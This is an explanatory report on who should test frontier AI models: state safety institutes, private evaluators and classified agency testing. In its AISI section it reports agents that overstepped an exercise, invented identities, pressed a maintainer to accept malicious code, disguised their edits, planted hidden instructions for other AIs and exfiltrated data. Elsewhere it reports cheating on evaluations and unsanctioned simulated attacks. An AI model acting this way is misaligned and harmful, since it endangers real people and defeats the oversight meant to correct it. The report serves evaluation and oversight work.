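# Who should test frontier AI models: state safety institutes or private assurance firms

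## What frontier model testing involves and who does it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, defines them as models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Developers test these models themselves, and outsiders often test them too, because a company that stands to profit from a release has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is safe. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

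A government that wants tests it can trust has three broad options. It can hire testers and examine models itself, as the United Kingdom does through its AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It can approve private testers to examine models on its behalf. Or it can leave the testing to developers and the outsiders they bring in, and have public officials check the work. Governments can also mix these arrangements, since testing includes several kinds of work that different organisations can do.

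### What the tests look for

Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities. The priorities in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from its first year, include chemical and biological misuse, offensive hacking, and a model's ability to carry out long sequences of actions on its own in ways that might limit human oversight.

Safeguards need separate tests. A developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests and often adds filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous inputs or outputs. The tester attacks these defences to see how much effort it takes to get past them. A model that contains a lot of knowledge about nerve agents may still pose little risk if nobody can extract it, so a capability score is a poor guide to risk without a safeguard result.

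Testers also examine the model's own conduct, including whether it deceives its users, cheats on a task or oversteps its permissions when nobody has asked it to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with the extreme case, "scheming", in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Conduct is hard to test, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found. It reported in 2026 that its pre-release checks had given no warning of the serious misalignment that Claude Mythos 5 showed in a cybersecurity incident. It has since added tests aimed at such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which tests whether the model stays within bounds rather than how skilled it is.

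The cheapest test is a set of questions that software puts to the model, with a second language model marking the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a multi-step task. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, either working through a set scenario or pursuing an open goal such as making a lot of money. Uplift studies are the slowest method and compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

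CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of whether a model is capable from tests of whether it is useful to somebody. The two can give different results. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study, on models far weaker than today's, in which participants' own expertise made more difference to their planning of a biological attack than access to a language model did. Every method relies on proxies, because nobody carries out an attack to see whether the model helps. Someone therefore has to judge how much risk a score implies.

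### Access and elicitation

How much testers can find out about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. The usual terms for levels of access come from software security, and the table follows the version in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Access | What the tester can do | What it offers, and its limits |
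|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Reveals dangerous answers and weak safeguards, but no sample of inputs covers them all |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on the tester's own data | Gives steadier estimates and brings out latent abilities, but exposes some trade secrets |
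| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states, and retrain it towards an objective the tester chooses | Allows a direct search for hidden behaviour, at the greatest risk of theft |

The labels vary somewhat between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts fine-tuning, or further training, as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class its simpler forms as grey-box. The 2024 paper also names a fourth kind, "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. White-box testers can run procedures on the developer's own servers without being able to copy anything, so the developer need not hand over the model.

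Evaluators' access also depends on how much time they have with a model. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. AISI estimates that its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality control and reporting, while full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. A week therefore leaves time for little beyond the automated tests, which AISI regards as the least accurate tier.

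Testers also need access to the right version of the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model) shortly before public release, although the developer may have used the model internally long before. Results can change between checkpoints. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), which the version it tested earlier had not done.

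Access matters so much because testers need it for elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. A poor answer to a badly worded question may reflect the wording rather than the model's ability. Testers can draw out more with better prompts, software tools, extra training, ways round the safeguards and repeated attempts. If a model solves a task on one attempt in twenty, a single trial will probably record a failure, but the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a real attacker can keep trying. A success proves that the ability exists, but a failure shows only that the tester did not find it with the tools and time available. AISI concedes that its methods fall some way short of what a well-motivated user could achieve.

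In a schematic example based on AISI's published practice, a tester wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. The tester first writes down the path to harm, specifying who the attacker is and which skills the attacker lacks. It then builds a "capture the flag" exercise by hiding text in a target computer system, so that retrieving the text proves the break-in. It sets milestones so that partial progress earns credit, has human experts attempt the exercise for comparison, and sets the scoring rules in advance.

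Once the developer grants access, ideally to a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests, the tester tunes its prompts and tools on practice tasks. It keeps the real exercise separate because tuning on it would inflate the score. Suppose the model then captures the flag in three of twenty runs, while earlier models never passed the second milestone. Specialists read the transcripts and try to get the model further by hand. The tester sends its findings to the developer, which may strengthen its filters, delay the release or go ahead with it.

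### Five jobs, and possibly five answers

CSET divides the design of an evaluation into choosing what to measure, choosing how to measure it and working out what the results mean. The whole process, from designing a test to acting on its result, involves five jobs: devising the method, running the test, interpreting the result, checking a test that someone else has run, and deciding what to do in response.

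Devising a test method takes knowledge of both the threat and the technology, and some of the knowledge about threats is secret. A government laboratory may be best placed to design a weapons test, while a private firm may design a better test of software agents. Methods also need continual updating. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes frontier models scoring so high on routine cyber tests that developers and evaluators struggle to measure them. Others can run a test they did not devise if they have engineers, computing power and access to the model. For example, anyone can use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running evaluations.

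Interpreting the results is harder to delegate. A score on a set of virology questions means little until someone judges what an attacker could already find in a textbook, and national-security agencies may know more about that than a contractor does. But the interpreter also needs to know how the test was run, because a score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the testers failed to draw out its abilities. This puts a practical limit on how far a government can divide the work among different organizations.

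Developers already buy outside checking as a separate service. OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations, which outsiders run, from methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. In a third form, expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessors may also supplement a developer's staff where it lacks expertise or resources. An assessor in that role is closer to a contractor than to an examiner.

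Most testers have no say in what happens after a test. The developer normally decides whether to release the model. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) points out that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. A regulator could hold that power without running any tests, provided someone had decided beforehand which results would trigger which action.

The answer to who should test can differ at each step, so two people who both say that government should test frontier models may want quite different institutions. For a biological test, state scientists might write the test, an approved company run it, the scientists interpret the results, a second evaluator review the whole exercise and a regulator decide what to do. Under full state testing, one public body at least designs the test, runs it and interprets the results. Under delegation, the state sets the terms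 and a private tester runs the test and perhaps designs it. Where the state acts as reviewer, the review may be its only job.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

AI companies and policymakers take their terms for outside scrutiny from older industries and use them loosely. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the international definitions. Testing determines characteristics of a thing by a specified procedure, and the results are evidence but do not guarantee anything. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented examination of records and other information to establish how far the subject meets specified requirements. Certification is a third party's statement that the subject meets those requirements.

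Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent to do particular tasks. The US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, for example, recognises private laboratories that assess products for workplace use, and audits them to make sure they follow its rules. "Assurance" covers all the work that gives outsiders grounds to trust a claim about an AI system.

An evaluation of a frontier model is at most one part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as well as the model, including the company's information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Much of what is now called AI auditing covers less. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, looked for an independent auditor, adherence to a standard and a risk assessment of the whole system. Most of the audits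 lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not identify the auditor. The review concludes that these exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

No one can yet certify a frontier model as safe in a meaningful sense. AISI judged in its first year that the science was too young for that. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) likewise found the assurance market not mature enough to gain the full benefit of accreditation, and the government chose to build up a profession first. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is preparing to accredit bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate would cover a company's management system but would not show whether its latest model can help to build a weapon.

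### The testers

Developers run the largest share of tests, if only because they have every version of the model and all the information about it. They use the results to guide their safeguards and release decisions.

State safety institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models and study how to evaluate them. Kore and Dhawan stress in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that most lack direct regulatory power. The two most relevant here are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

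Some evaluators are non-profits, separate from both the developers and the state. Beth Barnes founded METR, the best known, because she believed a neutral third party should develop evaluations. According to TIME, she left OpenAI in 2022 partly for that reason. Apollo Research, a London organisation that specialises in deceptive AI, is usually named alongside METR, but CEPA calls it a start-up, and the line between non-profit and commercial evaluators is not sharp.

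Companies sell testing as a service. Scale AI moved into testing from preparing training data, and Gray Swan moved into it from AI security. Haize Labs, another testing company, took part in red teaming OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sherwood News reports that red-team members usually sign non-disclosure agreements covering some of what they find.

### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The UK set up the taskforce that became AISI in April 2023, and the US announced its own institute that November, the month of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. An international network of institutes followed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In February 2025, AISI changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, and the US institute agreed to have Scale AI test models. The EU published its Code of Practice later that year, and the UK published its assurance roadmap in September. According to CEPA, the US added a classified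 benchmarking process to CAISI's work in June 2026. Leading developers promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November, though Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these gave less access than the company's chief executive had promised.

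## Testing by state safety institutes

AISI and CAISI test frontier models with their own staff, but neither can require a developer to provide a model. Both rely on voluntary agreements, so what an institute can learn about a model depends first on what the developer is willing to share.

### From agreement to published result

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, under each memorandum of understanding the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after public release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models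 jointly.

Later agreements mix testing with research. Microsoft signed with both institutes in May 2026, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes what each side will do. With CAISI, the company is developing methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and finding ways to misuse a system. With AISI, it is studying dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Joint research gives developers a reason to sign, but it also makes the institutes collaborators of the companies they test.

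The institute then chooses which models to test. In 2024, AISI focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available, and it suggested using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough way to identify them. It admitted that this could miss other risky systems. It also thought a better scheme would include retesting a model after a major update, or when someone outside the company found a new way to extend its abilities.

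For a cyber test, AISI runs the model as an agent on the institute's research platform, inside virtual machines that separate it from other systems. Developers let AISI switch off their classifiers so the testers can measure what the model could do for an attacker who had bypassed them. The testers compare the model's score with those of other models and of people, either experts or novices depending on the type of attacker being considered.

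Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests come first. If they show a worrying rise in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks drawing out more of that ability by hand and devising new attacks. Only a large jump or an alarming result at that stage leads to full red teaming and, in some cases, uplift studies. Running all these stages in sequence would take a month or more, which launch schedules may not allow. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported an estimate that independent evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. That leaves little time for anything beyond the automated tests, and AISI considers it an open question how often these miss something the slower tests would find.

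The institute sends its findings to the developer. The most useful findings are often specific, such as an attack that got past a safeguard, because the developer can then block it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes only some of its testing public. Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 models, without naming them, but had published only two detailed evaluations. The tests of the unnamed models involved 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. AISI has since published more about individual models. *Updates on AISI's work* lists 2026 evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra by name.

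### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had announced the model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. Outsiders without special access therefore could not check Anthropic's claims about it.

The hardest part of the test that Mythos Preview completed was The Last Ones, a cyber range in which an agent has to work through 32 steps to take over a simulated network. AISI estimates that this would take human experts around 20 hours. AISI gave the model ten attempts and a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared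 with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how reliable the model is. If the attempts were independent, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. But the more important finding was that a model could complete the attack at all. The result is also a lower bound, because performance was still improving when the agents reached the token limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect to do better.

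A range of this kind usually contains a route that its designers intended the attacker to find, which makes it easier than a real network. The AI Security Institute has since built a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network. The network's design went through a security review, and the builders planted no way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models solved it with their safeguards off.

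### The argument for testing in-house

A private company could build a cyber range too, so the quality of AISI's tests does not by itself show that government should run them. Supporters of government testing usually make four claims: the state sells nothing to developers, it has threat information that others lack, developers will show it more, and the public can hold it to account.

A civil servant on a public salary has no financial reason to avoid upsetting developers, unlike an evaluator that depends on their fees. AISI lists freedom from conflicts of interest, including the freedom to choose which risks to examine, among the benefits of independent evaluation. But it claims this benefit for independent evaluators in general, so the state has an advantage only over evaluators that developers pay.

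A tester can want things other than money from a developer. AISI needs models to test, and a company that dislikes its findings can withhold its next model. A government may also want its own AI industry to succeed, which gives it a reason to play down an alarming result about a domestic company. Defenders of state testing can reply that every evaluator depends on developers for access as long as access is voluntary, and that a private firm living on fees also depends on them for money. This is a fair reply to people who prefer commercial testers, but a weaker one to people who prefer non-profits that take no money from developers.

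The claim about threat information is stronger, at least for weapons and cyberattacks. AISI argues that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. Without this information, testers may measure how much a model helps with a step that was never difficult. AISI gets it from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and others in the national security community. Microsoft agrees that the institutes and the agencies behind them have expertise that nobody else has, although it said so when announcing a partnership, which gave it a reason to praise its partners.

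Much of this knowledge, however, belongs to the agencies and reaches the institute through partnerships. Officials could brief a security-cleared company in the same way, or the agencies could run classified tests themselves. Each extra organisation that learns a secret makes a leak more likely, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive tests within government. That reason doesn't apply to tests that involve no secrets. For example, a tester can notice that a model is cheating without an intelligence briefing, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

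Developers can be as open with private evaluators as with state institutes. They let AISI disable classifiers, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies run internally, but Anthropic has also given a METR team employee-like access. Developers can also stop giving the state access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

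This was not a complete break. Three days later AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. Its December results also covered GPT-6.2 Astra, though it may have run those tests after the launch. Still, a company that can refuse access has some control over which models AISI tests and when. Parliament could remove that control by making access compulsory, but such a law could equally give access to a government-approved private tester, so it would not settle who should do the testing.

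Elected bodies can hold state institutes to account, but a private evaluator need not answer to them. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, and Congress can question the officials who run CAISI. Congress began to do so in August 2026, when it asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Voters cannot judge an institute whose results they never see, and national security and commercial confidentiality both give it reasons to withhold them. Legislators can sometimes see secret material in private, which partly answers this objection. A more serious problem is that a minister who has to answer for an embarrassing finding has a motive to suppress it, and usually the authority. Making an institute more independent of ministers would reduce that danger, but it would also weaken the accountability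 to voters that is supposed to justify state testing.

Early in Donald Trump's second term, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued for keeping the US institute and giving it more money (*On the US AI Safety Institute*, Hyperdimensional). The White House personnel office had just suggested that agencies consider firing their probationary employees, a group that included nearly all of the institute's staff. Ball argued that a government exists partly to protect people from physical harm, so it needs to know before a frontier model is released whether the model could help a determined attacker cause a catastrophe. Because the institute already had talented staff and agreements with developers, he thought closing it would only mean rebuilding it elsewhere.

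Ball, a critic of heavy AI regulation, was comfortable with the institute largely because it had no regulatory powers. He answered people who dismissed catastrophic risks as science fiction by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just warned of them in their own safety documents. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Ball argued that sceptics had to explain why the companies were wrong or lying.

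Ball argues persuasively that government needs to understand these models, but that doesn't show government should be the main tester. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want private evaluators to do most of the testing, with a small public team that can repeat the most important tests. The argument also assumes that the institute stays competent and that its findings reach the people who need them. The two institutes' records differ a good deal on both counts.

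### AISI's record

AISI is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In early 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it had about two dozen researchers, some recruited from AI companies. By May it had more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco. Its budget is now roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, based on Associated Press figures.

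AISI's legal position is weaker than its budget might suggest. It gets models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News noted, so a developer that refuses breaks no law. Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers could reorganise it without a vote in Parliament. Its announcements up to late October 2026 include a joint statement with Germany and agreements with Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute, but no step towards establishing it in law.

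The hardest test of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) competence came in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. They gave the agents open internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations.

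In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

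AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and the runs were not independent because some agents built on what others had left.

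AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond its scope, but in others the agent misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed. Staff had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system for monitoring the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected the problem on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

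The investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI admitted that several cases came close to causing it. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it in a secure, isolated environment. No technical barrier would have stopped the agents if these two people had been less careful.

AISI had disclosed all this by early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that Anthropic promised to investigate with AISI, while OpenAI said that its agents had broken the rules on internet access. AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised not to resume them until it had made three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made the changes, with support from the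 NCSC, and was ready to resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reviewed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI now assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, so containment must not depend on the model's restraint.

Meanwhile, AISI had found a safer way to look for the same behaviour. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI gave it cyber evaluations in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so that nothing the agent did could reach the outside world. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. As in July, the attacks included creating fake identities. However, a model that notices it is in a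 simulation may behave differently. AISI could not establish when the July agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so it is hard to know how well misconduct in simulations predicts misconduct in the real world.

The episode supports the claim that a state tester can be open about its mistakes. AISI published an account that embarrassed it, with enough detail for other evaluators to learn from. But AISI had investigated itself. Although it is a public body, it still needed an outside check, and it asked METR, a private non-profit, for an independent review.

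The pause is a stronger argument against relying on one tester. AISI did not run its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months, and developers were still releasing models during that time. A private monopoly would have had the same weakness. The failure also wasn't unique to government, since AISI counts its incident as one of several across the sector that summer, including others at OpenAI and Anthropic.

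### CAISI's record

CAISI, the American institute, began with much the same method as AISI. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the Trump administration took office, CAISI continued testing and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

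In May 2026 CAISI gained access to more models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. The Commerce Department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the White House had begun to reconsider its hands-off approach after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, and was considering mandatory reviews of all new models. CAISI had agreements with five leading developers, but the standards it would use to test their models remained unclear.

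CAISI had little money or stability to make use of this access. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million a year. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director and left after four days, reportedly under pressure. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned a few months later. Since then, the head of NIST, CAISI's parent body, has also served as acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

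*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published on 10 June, relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The story relied on people familiar with the matter, but later events broadly fit it. Congress was asking about the missing reports by August, and the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

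Despite the halt, AISI released a joint assessment with CAISI in late July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber abilities. The halt may have covered only CAISI's own reports, or only some subjects. Officials may also have been happy to publish a result favorable to American companies, although a single case can't establish that.

In November the Associated Press added that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Both could be right, since a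 better-funded institute might test more models and still publish nothing about them.

Ball had considered the institute fairly safe politically because it could not regulate anyone, but that does not protect it from politicians. His central argument still holds, because it requires only that the government understand what frontier models can do, and CAISI can inform the White House without publishing its findings. The claim that the public can hold a state tester to account is much weaker, because outsiders can't check unpublished findings and other evaluators can't learn from them.

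## Classified testing by intelligence agencies and government laboratories

The Trump administration reportedly chose to stop CAISI's public reports, but some tests, such as those that check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, would have to stay secret under any administration. Good test questions cover steps that most people get wrong, so a list of them would show a would-be bomb-maker where the difficulties lie. Correct answers are dangerous in themselves, and marking a model's answers takes someone who already knows the correct ones, which in this field usually means someone with a security clearance.

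Testers also keep their questions secret because leaked questions may end up in the next model's training data, and its score would then reflect memory rather than ability. A private company can keep its questions secret too, but it can't grant its staff security clearances, which limits who can test for nuclear risks.

### Nuclear testing

Anthropic explained in 2025 that a private company has trouble assessing nuclear risks alone because the relevant information is so sensitive. To deal with this problem, it had partnered in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a further aim of the partnership, finding ways to deploy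 Claude safely in top-secret settings, which made the government a likely user of the model it was testing.

After the red teaming, NNSA staff drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's classification level low enough to share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

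The NNSA could not release classified material, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they had to check the classifier without sharing that data. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

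The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless prompts, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were weapons queries, so a set of about 300 would contain only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Even a low rate matters because very few people who ask a chatbot about nuclear physics are trying to build a bomb. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand were a real attempt, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every attempt caught.

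When Anthropic began running it on a share of real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic considers this a success, but its account gives no error rates for real traffic. It also omits what the NNSA's year of red teaming found, so the public can see how well the classifier did on artificial prompts but not how much the models knew about weapons.

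Still, the project is a good example of how a government can split the work with a company. The NNSA supplied the secret knowledge and marked the answers, while Anthropic did the engineering. People without clearances could use the resulting tool, and Anthropic promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

In November 2024, the US government announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this kind of expertise across its agencies (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, chaired it. The first members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends classified networks. Others came from Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health,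 and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL, 2024). They planned to develop evaluation methods and conduct joint red teaming on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military risks.

TRAINS thus put a civilian technical body in charge of coordinating people who held the secrets. Tech Jack Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026), citing NIST, put its membership at more than ten agencies in May 2026, but it is hard to tell how much testing the taskforce has done. A month later the president gave the NSA the leading role in a new testing scheme.

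### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold for a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials including the head of CISA and the White House's National Cyber Director. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who also get the model early. Those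 partners might include power grid operators or banks, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That may be well before the public gets it, although Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes the 30 days as a period before publication. The limit is tight because AISI's full sequence of tests takes a month or more, and the government may need some of the 30 days to set up secure access. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign. David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the cut because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

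The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role. Section 3 of the order doesn't mention CAISI, and the NSA director makes the decision about each model. CEPA therefore overstated CAISI's part when it described the classified benchmark as an addition to CAISI's work.

Section 3 also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued that the scheme is less voluntary than it looks, because a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label, or see or contest the benchmark behind it. The order lets officials decide when to share assessments with developers, "as appropriate".

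Koopman is right about the label, but how much it matters in practice depends on timing. Before release, the NSA will usually need the developer's help to test a model, so a company that doesn't take part may avoid the label for a while. After release, the NSA can test the model like anyone else. The order sets no penalty for being covered, but a customer or another government department might still treat the label as a warning.

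The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to more practical gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark needs and which organisations should do the technical work. It is also limited to cyber capabilities, so nuclear and biological weapons play no part in deciding whether a model is covered, even though the need for secret questions is easiest to defend there.

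### The framework that the White House did not publish

A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month after that deadline, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described both secret safety measures agreed with companies and complaints from lawmakers about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

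At the end of August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director had not said which companies were taking part. Access to every model would go further than the order, which provides for government access to models that meet the cyber threshold. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, because it can't know whether a model meets the threshold until someone has tested it. But testing every model to find the covered ones is a much larger job than the order describes, and it gives the companies more to lose from a leak.

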